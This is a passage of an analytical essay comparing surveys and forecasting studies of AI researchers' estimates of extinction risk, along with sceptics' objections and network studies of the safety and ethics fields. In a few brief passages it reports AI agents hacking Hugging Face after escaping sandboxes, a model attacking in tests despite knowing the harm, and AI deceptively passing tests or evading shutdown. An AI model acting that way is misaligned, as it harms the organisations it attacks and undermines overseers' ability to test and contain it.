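Surveys can avoid the selection problem, because the organisers choose whom to survey before knowing their views. The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A team at University College London found that only 3.4% named existential risk when asked what most worried them about AI.

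### Four ways to ask about extinction

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (published October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues sent a survey in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Nearly all of the 2,778 respondents answered this question, and nearly all answered one of three direct questions about extinction, which the researchers assigned at random.

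| What the question asked about | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once machines can do every task | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 10% | 51% |

Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one way AI could cause extinction. Respondents asked about loss of control still gave slightly higher answers. In that group, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked about AI in general. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the median doubled because answers cluster at round numbers and the share who said 10% or more passed half. Comparing only the medians makes the two groups look much further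 apart than they are.

Wording had a bigger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but those asked about every occupation put the date at 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a study of American college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold, depending on whether the question came with examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are probably harder to sway than that. But in a 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, so the 5% is not a reliable measurement. It is safer to say that most respondents did not dismiss the danger, since 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

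### One open question

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In June and July 2024 they sent survey invitations to 99,516 authors chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers on a popular preprint website. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer.

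The UCL team sorted the answers by hand after software gave unhelpful results, and gave each answer up to three labels. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, and a separate label for alignment and control, meaning whether AI does what people want and stays under their control, was at 4.0%.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the labels involved subjective judgement and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Karanam points to the larger group worried about control or alignment. Three smaller labels also overlap with existential risk: advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). All five labels add up to 12%, but that estimate is too high because one answer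 could have several labels and some of these answers weren't about catastrophe. The share of researchers whose main worry was something like losing control of AI is therefore between 3.4% and 12%.

### Why both results can be true

People can take a risk seriously without naming it as their main worry. An AI researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of a flood of fake news could easily name fake news as the main worry. This researcher would be among the 38 to 51% in the AI Impacts survey but not among the 3.4% in the UCL survey.

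When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of harms to tick, the use of people's data without consent was among the three harms ticked most often. In the open question, only 4.0% of answers concerned privacy and 1.1% concerned training data. The small share of answers about privacy therefore doesn't show that most researchers are unconcerned about it, and the same applies to extinction.

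The two surveys mostly agree when they ask about similar things, and in both, researchers ranked misinformation well above runaway AI as a concern. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh, behind inequality and bias.

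Researchers in both surveys were also fairly optimistic. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The 3.4% figure is evidence against the claim that AI researchers as a group regard extinction as the most pressing problem, but it is of little use for estimating how many of them think extinction is possible.

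### Who answered and who didn't

| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June to July 2024 |
| People invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Responses used | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% of working addresses | 7.6% started; 4.3% in the final data |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Funders | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund | British public research funders |

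Most people invited to either survey did not respond. Low response rates are normal for surveys this large, but they can bias the results if people with certain opinions are more likely to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues assume this happened to some extent but don't try to measure it.

Grace and colleagues did more to prevent nonresponse bias and check for it. Their invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk, and 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. They also compared public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Women, people in industry and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had guessed that senior people would be less likely to respond. She told Scientific American that she ignored her own invitation because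 she doesn't generally reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

Worried people may still have been keener to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace admits that AI safety researchers probably were, but points out that only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. She also found that people who had discussed the subject a few times at most gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the result, but it doesn't rule out that sceptics stayed away.

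At least one prominent sceptic declined to answer the survey after reading its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, because not every researcher accepts that assumption and almost any answer based on it could support an alarming conclusion.

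He is right about the question in the first row of the table above, but the three direct questions about extinction didn't make that assumption, and the answers to them were higher. His other complaint is stronger. He doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to back up their figures. AI Impacts' best defence against bias makes this problem worse, because it relies on the 5% given by people who are unlikely to be campaigners but had hardly thought about the subject. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

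A very small informal poll suggested to Grace that about 10% of those who didn't respond might, like Dietterich, have had reasons connected with their opinions, though she thinks that figure is too high. If all of that 10% would have put the risk near zero, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the share of researchers who see a serious risk would fall from 38% to about 35%, and the median would still be 5%. If the sceptics made up more than about 16% of non-respondents, the median would drop below 5%. The finding that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk is therefore more secure than the median.

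### Did donors' money affect the answers?

Grace and colleagues received money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's fund, and they thank Tallinn, William MacAskill and Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger for help with the research. The survey is clearly not independent of effective altruism, although they did not choose respondents for any connection with the movement.

Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone because this kind of work is easy to fund. She adds that a lot of the money went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to feel obliged to put it back. This fairly answers the charge that she tilted the results, but funders can also influence which questions researchers ask. Donors who worry about extinction paid for a survey that asked thousands of people for the probability of extinction. The UCL team, who work on responsible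 innovation and public participation, asked an open question and found a wide range of social concerns. It helps to have both surveys because each team asked about what interested it.

In these surveys, researchers' concern did not grow as effective altruist funding grew, as it should have if the funding had created the concern. The median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, the year Open Philanthropy began its AI risk programme, and it was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. The share who gave a chance of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though the pause letter and the extinction statement both came out between those two surveys. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that the 2023 campaign frightened researchers.

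The field as a whole did not react to ChatGPT and GPT-4 as Hinton and Bengio did. Researchers moved their forecast for machines that can do every task from 2060 to 2047, but didn't become more worried about what would happen then. They may have taken the new systems as evidence about when such machines would arrive, but not about whether people could control them. Or 5% may just be the number people give for anything that seems unlikely but alarming, in which case it might have stayed the same whatever happened.

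The survey results give only slight support to Kyunghyun Cho's suspicion that donors sway junior researchers. Among people who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% overall. But the share was 55% among those who had started a doctorate by 2003, before effective altruism had a name. Answers about extinction varied more by geography. The median estimate was 10% among people who had taken their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who had taken theirs in Europe or North America, which fits the high level of concern in Zeng's survey in China.

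### Do people worry more when they know more?

Surveys also show which parts of the case for existential risk ordinary researchers accept. In AI Impacts' survey, 54% thought Stuart Russell's problem of badly chosen objectives was very important or among the most important in the field. Of 11 traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, the typical respondent thought only one, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them. A fast intelligence explosion therefore has limited support among ordinary researchers, as it does among famous ones.

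In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked how well researchers knew the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea. Some of them must have got the idea outside the technical literature on AI safety, perhaps by working it out themselves or from films.

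Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well. But the correlations were mostly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Part of the link may come from the AI safety researchers who made up 9% of the sample, since they were both well read on AI safety and very worried.

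Field suspects that many sceptics haven't met the arguments. If so, scepticism from most AI researchers is weak evidence about how good the arguments are. But the causation could also run the other way, with worry leading people to read about AI safety and learn its jargon, while those who find the idea silly never start reading or soon stop.

Field also ran a small experiment. He gave each participant one of four short texts at random, including a piece by Russell and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants' opinions hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that learning about the subject persuades people, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Field was on the ERA fellowship, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and he acknowledges that people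 interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

AI Impacts found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. One table in the paper shows a far bigger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That table is probably wrong, because the share across all respondents was 38%, which would mean almost nobody in the middle group gave more than 10%. The smaller gap is more believable, but it has the same two explanations as Field's result. Separating them would require offering a proper course on AI safety, assigning places at random, and comparing the two groups a year later.

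### Safety leaders and newer surveys

People who work on these risks professionally give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, five times AI Impacts' usual figure, and the lowest answer was 5%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the 2026 question covered all causes, including nuclear war. Some respondents also thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction, and one put the chance of extinction below 10%.

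These 59 people had chosen to work on existential risk, accepted an invitation to a summit about it and agreed to share their answers. Somebody who put the risk at 0.1% would probably not have chosen to work on it. The 59 may also know more about the risk than anyone else, which raises the same puzzle as Field's survey. Either way, the 25% figure describes opinion in and around the movement, and quoting it as the view of AI researchers would be misleading.

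Even this group leaned slightly, on average, towards spending less on the problem of machines seizing power for themselves, while 43 of its 59 members wanted more spent on the danger that people would use AI to take over.

Both large surveys are now old. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but in 2026 AI solved several such problems. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, still uses the 2023 answers as its human comparison. It put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their answers are not a substitute for a new survey of people, because the models were trained on what people have written.

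*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest expert figures, from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel was asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then. Such a catastrophe could be much less severe than extinction, so these answers don't show whether experts have become more worried since 2023. They suggest that an expert's estimate of the danger depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve, and progress in 2026 has probably changed many researchers' expectations.

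## Prominent researchers who reject the concern

Like Hinton and Bengio, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have won the Turing Award, but neither thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity. Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, agree with them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the two Princeton sceptics who contributed to the 2026 international report, think the worry relies on a mistaken picture of how technology spreads. Anyone who cites Hinton and Bengio as evidence of danger should also count these six researchers as evidence against it.

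How much a researcher's dissent counts against the concern depends on how many researchers good arguments would persuade. Suppose, as in the earlier example about famous names, that good arguments for the danger would alarm 40% of eminent researchers and bad ones 5%. Each alarmed researcher then multiplies the odds that the arguments are good by 8, while each unworried one multiplies them by 0.63 (60% divided by 95%), a much smaller change, because most researchers would be unworried either way. But if good arguments would alarm 90% of them, each dissent would divide the odds by nearly 10. LeCun's and Sutton's dissent is therefore harder to explain for people who call the case for existential risk overwhelming than for people who call it plausible.

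### Sutton and the pause letter

Bengio approached Sutton about signing the pause letter in 2023, and Sutton refused. By that November, Sutton had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, and he told Brownell that he didn't find their stories of runaway AI particularly plausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said. He thought Bengio and Hinton had no worthwhile arguments either.

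Bostrom's book does contain an argument, so Sutton presumably means that the argument isn't good. Sutton's opinion still deserves weight because he went to the original sources, whereas Field suspects that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments in them.

Sutton hasn't moderated his view since. In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, he said the concerns were overblown and that he feared AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems. In September 2025 he told a conference that people who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Four days later he said it was too early to regulate general AI, BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) reports.

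Richard Sutton is calm partly because he considers it inevitable that machines will succeed humans. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that people will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. He suggested that people could see the machines as their offspring. Bostrom would accept much of that and still call the result a possible catastrophe. Sutton therefore supports one step of the classic argument, that greater intelligence brings power. He disagrees with Bostrom partly over whether the outcome would be bad, and expertise in machine learning is little help with that question.

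### Is human-level AI far away?

LeCun accepts that machines may one day surpass people, but he thinks today's machines are far from doing so. When asked at a summit in India whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called AI "still not very good at reasoning" and pointed to AI researchers' long history of over-optimism. Snyder (2025) reported in *Edmonton AI pioneer Richard Sutton wins Turing Award* that Sutton also believes current language models "aren't on the path to true intelligence".

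Four months after LeCun's remark about reasoning, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million reward. Formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this with a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Eric Schmidt predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025, but Gary Marcus, another well-known critic of language models, called his forecast "pure fantasy". LeCun's remark is now very hard to defend, at least for mathematics.

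His complaint that language models don't understand the physical world holds up better, because proving theorems doesn't require that understanding. But an AI system might not need to be good at everything to be dangerous. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) responds to people who think a chatbot can't seize power without robots. He argues that it could deceive or persuade humans into doing the physical work.

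Even if Sutton is right about language models, he could be wrong to be relaxed about timing. Todd lists reinforcement learning, the field Sutton helped found, as one of the four drivers of recent progress, so AI companies no longer rely only on imitating human text.

### Would a capable AI want power?

Other objections don't depend on how soon human-level AI arrives. LeCun thinks the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. Mitchell told the newspaper El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". She called the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the interview.

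Häggström objects that a similar argument confuses facts with values, since a machine could know that people think killing is wrong without making it a goal to avoid killing. The British test of Mythos 5 gives this objection some support, because the model often attacked in situations where, when asked, it answered that an attack would do harm.

After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI's sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right that better engineering would have prevented the hack. But Wiener and Russell warned about this kind of machine, one that does what people asked in a way nobody wanted. A better sandbox would contain such a machine but wouldn't change what it does if it gets out.

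### Would society have time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* has become the standard statement of a more moderate scepticism. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. Researchers have to invent a method, then companies have to build products with it, then people have to change how they work, which is usually the slowest part. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it.

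They also doubt that anyone would give an AI control of something important before it had proved reliable on smaller tasks. They argue that a machine literal-minded enough to turn the world into paperclips would have failed much earlier, perhaps by stealing paperclips when sent to buy them. Ng made the related point in 2023 that people have plenty of practice controlling things more powerful than any individual, such as companies and states.

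This objection has held up much better than the forecasts about what AI can do. Todd acknowledges that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a deceptive AI would pass the small tests on purpose. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for, but testing gets harder as models learn to recognise tests. Slow adoption is also less reassuring if the danger comes from inside an AI company, because a hospital taking ten years to buy new software does not slow down an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

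### Does the concern distract?

Mitchell thinks focusing on extinction distracts from more important problems. LeCun worries about the warnings themselves, and told Axios that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, break down the argument that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms and find several of its steps unsupported, including the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that the warnings caused this, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Häggström, who says he favors the AI safety side, cites a 2023 study in which AI ethics gained attention and resources after that spring's open letters. Hoes and Gilardi's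 experiments with the public also suggest that the warnings don't distract, and the warnings could be true even if they did.

### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about these dangers to see whether they could persuade each other. In its first attempt, from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of short-term predictions, and the rest were experts. They discussed their forecasts in teams, and the institute offered money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

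Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among people who answered a follow-up survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

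Different expectations about timing explain only part of the gap. In the follow-up survey, the experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when it will take decades to find out who was right. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

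The experts are a poor sample of opinion outside effective altruism. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Although the superforecasters' estimates were low, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

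### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

Open Philanthropy paid for the second attempt, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about a question investigate it together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people took part over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned participants, who were all experts in the field.

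At the start of the discussion, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. The sceptics had put in a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

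This study is about as close as anyone has come to testing whether the case for existential risk persuades capable outsiders, and it mostly didn't persuade them. One reader of the results argued that the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2 or 3%, whereas people in AI safety may be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for funding research in which most of the outsiders rejected its view. The result is easier to trust because the funder might not have wanted it, as with Berkeley Earth's Koch-funded research.

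Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

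The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that clever species have often wiped out less clever ones. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more. AI agents have since attacked real organisations, so it would be worth asking the same 11 people again.

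### Superforecasters were too slow on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

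In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

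Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers service, so he isn't a neutral judge, although he is open about his own misses. Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a hacking test, the same forecasters were 20 points too low.

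This record only partly discredits the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, they were about as accurate as the experts, and accuracy had no clear relationship with how worried participants were. When superforecasters assumed that general AI would come by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction rose to only 1%. It might rise further if they assumed 2030. But mathematics benchmarks can't settle some of their doubts, such as whether AI could kill everyone even if it tried, or why it would bother to hunt down millions of people in remote places.

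### Whom do the dissenters depend on?

The six prominent dissenters give different and sometimes conflicting reasons, so they are unlikely to have copied each other. Sutton expects the most intelligent beings to end up with power, for example, whereas LeCun sees no link between intelligence and wanting to dominate. However, only one or two of the six make each argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write together, so their essay counts as roughly one opinion. LeCun and Mitchell argued on the same side of a public debate in June 2023, against Bengio and Tegmark. Superforecasters may also be less independent than they look. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

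LeCun, Sutton and Ng all have ties to the AI industry. Sutton works for Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, and led a DeepMind laboratory in Edmonton until Google's parent company closed it in 2023. These ties don't refute the three men's arguments, any more than grants refute Russell's. But Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor are more useful sources for a reader who suspects that industry money explains the scepticism. Narayanan and Kapoor may also have an incentive to be sceptical, since they wrote *AI Snake Oil* and have an audience that likes scepticism. Still, they work at a university, and their argument that society changes slowly has held up better through 2026 than LeCun's claim that AI can't reason.

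## What co-authorship and citation networks can measure

Grant records and memoirs can show how one scientist came to worry about AI, but checking people one at a time is slow. Network researchers study a whole field at once by drawing each scientist or paper as a dot and each recorded connection as a line. They can use the resulting map to measure how separate two groups of researchers are. Measuring whether one group got its opinions from the other is much harder, and apparently nobody has tried to do this for AI risk.

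### Three kinds of network

In a co-authorship network, a line joins two people who have written a paper together. They have probably exchanged ideas, though not necessarily about human extinction. Papers with many authors inflate these networks. A paper with 13 authors creates 78 pairs, some of whom may never have spoken.

A citation network links each paper to the earlier papers it cites. The direction of these links helps to show who could have influenced whom. But people also cite work they disagree with.

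Acknowledgement networks use the thanks at the end of a paper, which often include funders. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists an Open Philanthropy fellowship for one author, a US National Science Foundation fellowship for another and university funding for a third. It also thanks an MIT reading group, the audience at a summer fellowship's closing retreat and 15 people for conversations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists Open Philanthropy money for three authors and grants from public agencies, OpenAI or Google for others, and GovAI hosted a meeting to discuss a draft. A co-authorship map would show none of these links. Labelling either paper simply "EA-funded" or "not EA-funded" would also be misleading.

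Homophily is the share of links that join two members of the same group. It means little without a comparison to the share expected by chance, which depends on the groups' relative sizes. If people chose co-authors at random, homophily would be about 50% for two equal groups. It would be about 90% if one of the two groups made up 95% of the field, even though nobody was avoiding the other group.

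### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety researchers mostly try to stop AI systems from doing things nobody intended. AI ethics researchers mostly study bias, privacy and who should be held responsible for the harm AI does. The computer scientists Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

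Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the proportion of its keyword matches that were safety terms. Papers with only safety terms were "pure" safety, papers with only ethics terms were "pure" ethics, and papers with both were mixed. They scored authors the same way, by combining each author's papers, and built the network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1%, compared with roughly 50% for two groups of these sizes linking at random. Part of that gap comes from the method. Writing a safety paper together raises both people's safety scores, so co-authors tend to match. By these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The 83.1% must therefore depend on how Roytburg and Miller assigned mixed authors, who made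 up 51% of the authors in the network, to one side or the other.

The figure was tested against chance by shuffling the labels among authors and leaving the links unchanged. This also removes the automatic matching, so the real figure looks more impressive than it should. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among papers and then recompute each author's label.

They also report that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost any division of these people into two camps would leave a few prolific authors carrying most of the connections, so the finding is weak evidence of a special problem between safety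 and ethics.

The two fields also look less isolated when Roytburg and Miller count longer chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect, which is below the 21.5% they got with shuffled labels but above the 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics.

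None of these numbers measures dependence on effective altruism. Roytburg and Miller did not collect funding data. Their safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "testing" as well as "existential risk", so someone who studies how to trick chatbots and has never heard of Bostrom can count as a safety author. The network also starts in 2020, long after Russell's first warnings, and leaves out preprints and forum posts.

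In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) labelled 3,550 papers by source instead of by keyword. They counted papers from the two main ethics conferences as ethics, and took the safety papers from an earlier survey and from a list of laboratories and individuals that includes MIRI but also Meta. They found that both fields worry about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left the study of links between people to sociologists. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers can worry about the same problems without writing papers together, but neither study can show where anyone's concern came from.

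### Influence without joint papers

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community forms its beliefs. They call it an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club that reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job building language models. That student may have absorbed the whole case for existential risk without appearing in any co-authorship network.

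Ahmed and colleagues convincingly describe how influence could travel, but their account is qualitative, so it can't show how many researchers became worried in this way. They also chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Most academic fields have favourite books, career networks and prizes, so without a comparison, readers can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed.

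Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes ties that no publication database would record, including shared offices, close friendships and a marriage between a prominent safety researcher and an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had little to gain by raising the subject. The article also repeats a reason safety researchers gave David Krueger for not publishing in the usual places: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." If that attitude is common, a network based on conference papers will miss some of the most insular people in the field.

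### A network built around one man

In 2006 a congressional committee used a co-authorship network to question the independence of climate scientists. Michael Mann and two colleagues had used tree rings, ice cores and corals to estimate temperatures over the past thousand years. Their graph became known as the hockey stick, because it was fairly flat until a sharp rise in the 20th century. Joe Barton, the Republican who chaired the committee, wanted their statistics assessed, and Edward Wegman put together a small team to do it.

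In *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction*, Wegman, Scott and Said criticised Mann's statistics and then mapped his network of collaborators. They concluded that independent studies "may not be as independent as they might appear on the surface". The Wall Street Journal editorial *Hockey Stick Hokum* repeated the charge and called the leading climatologists "insular and close-knit".

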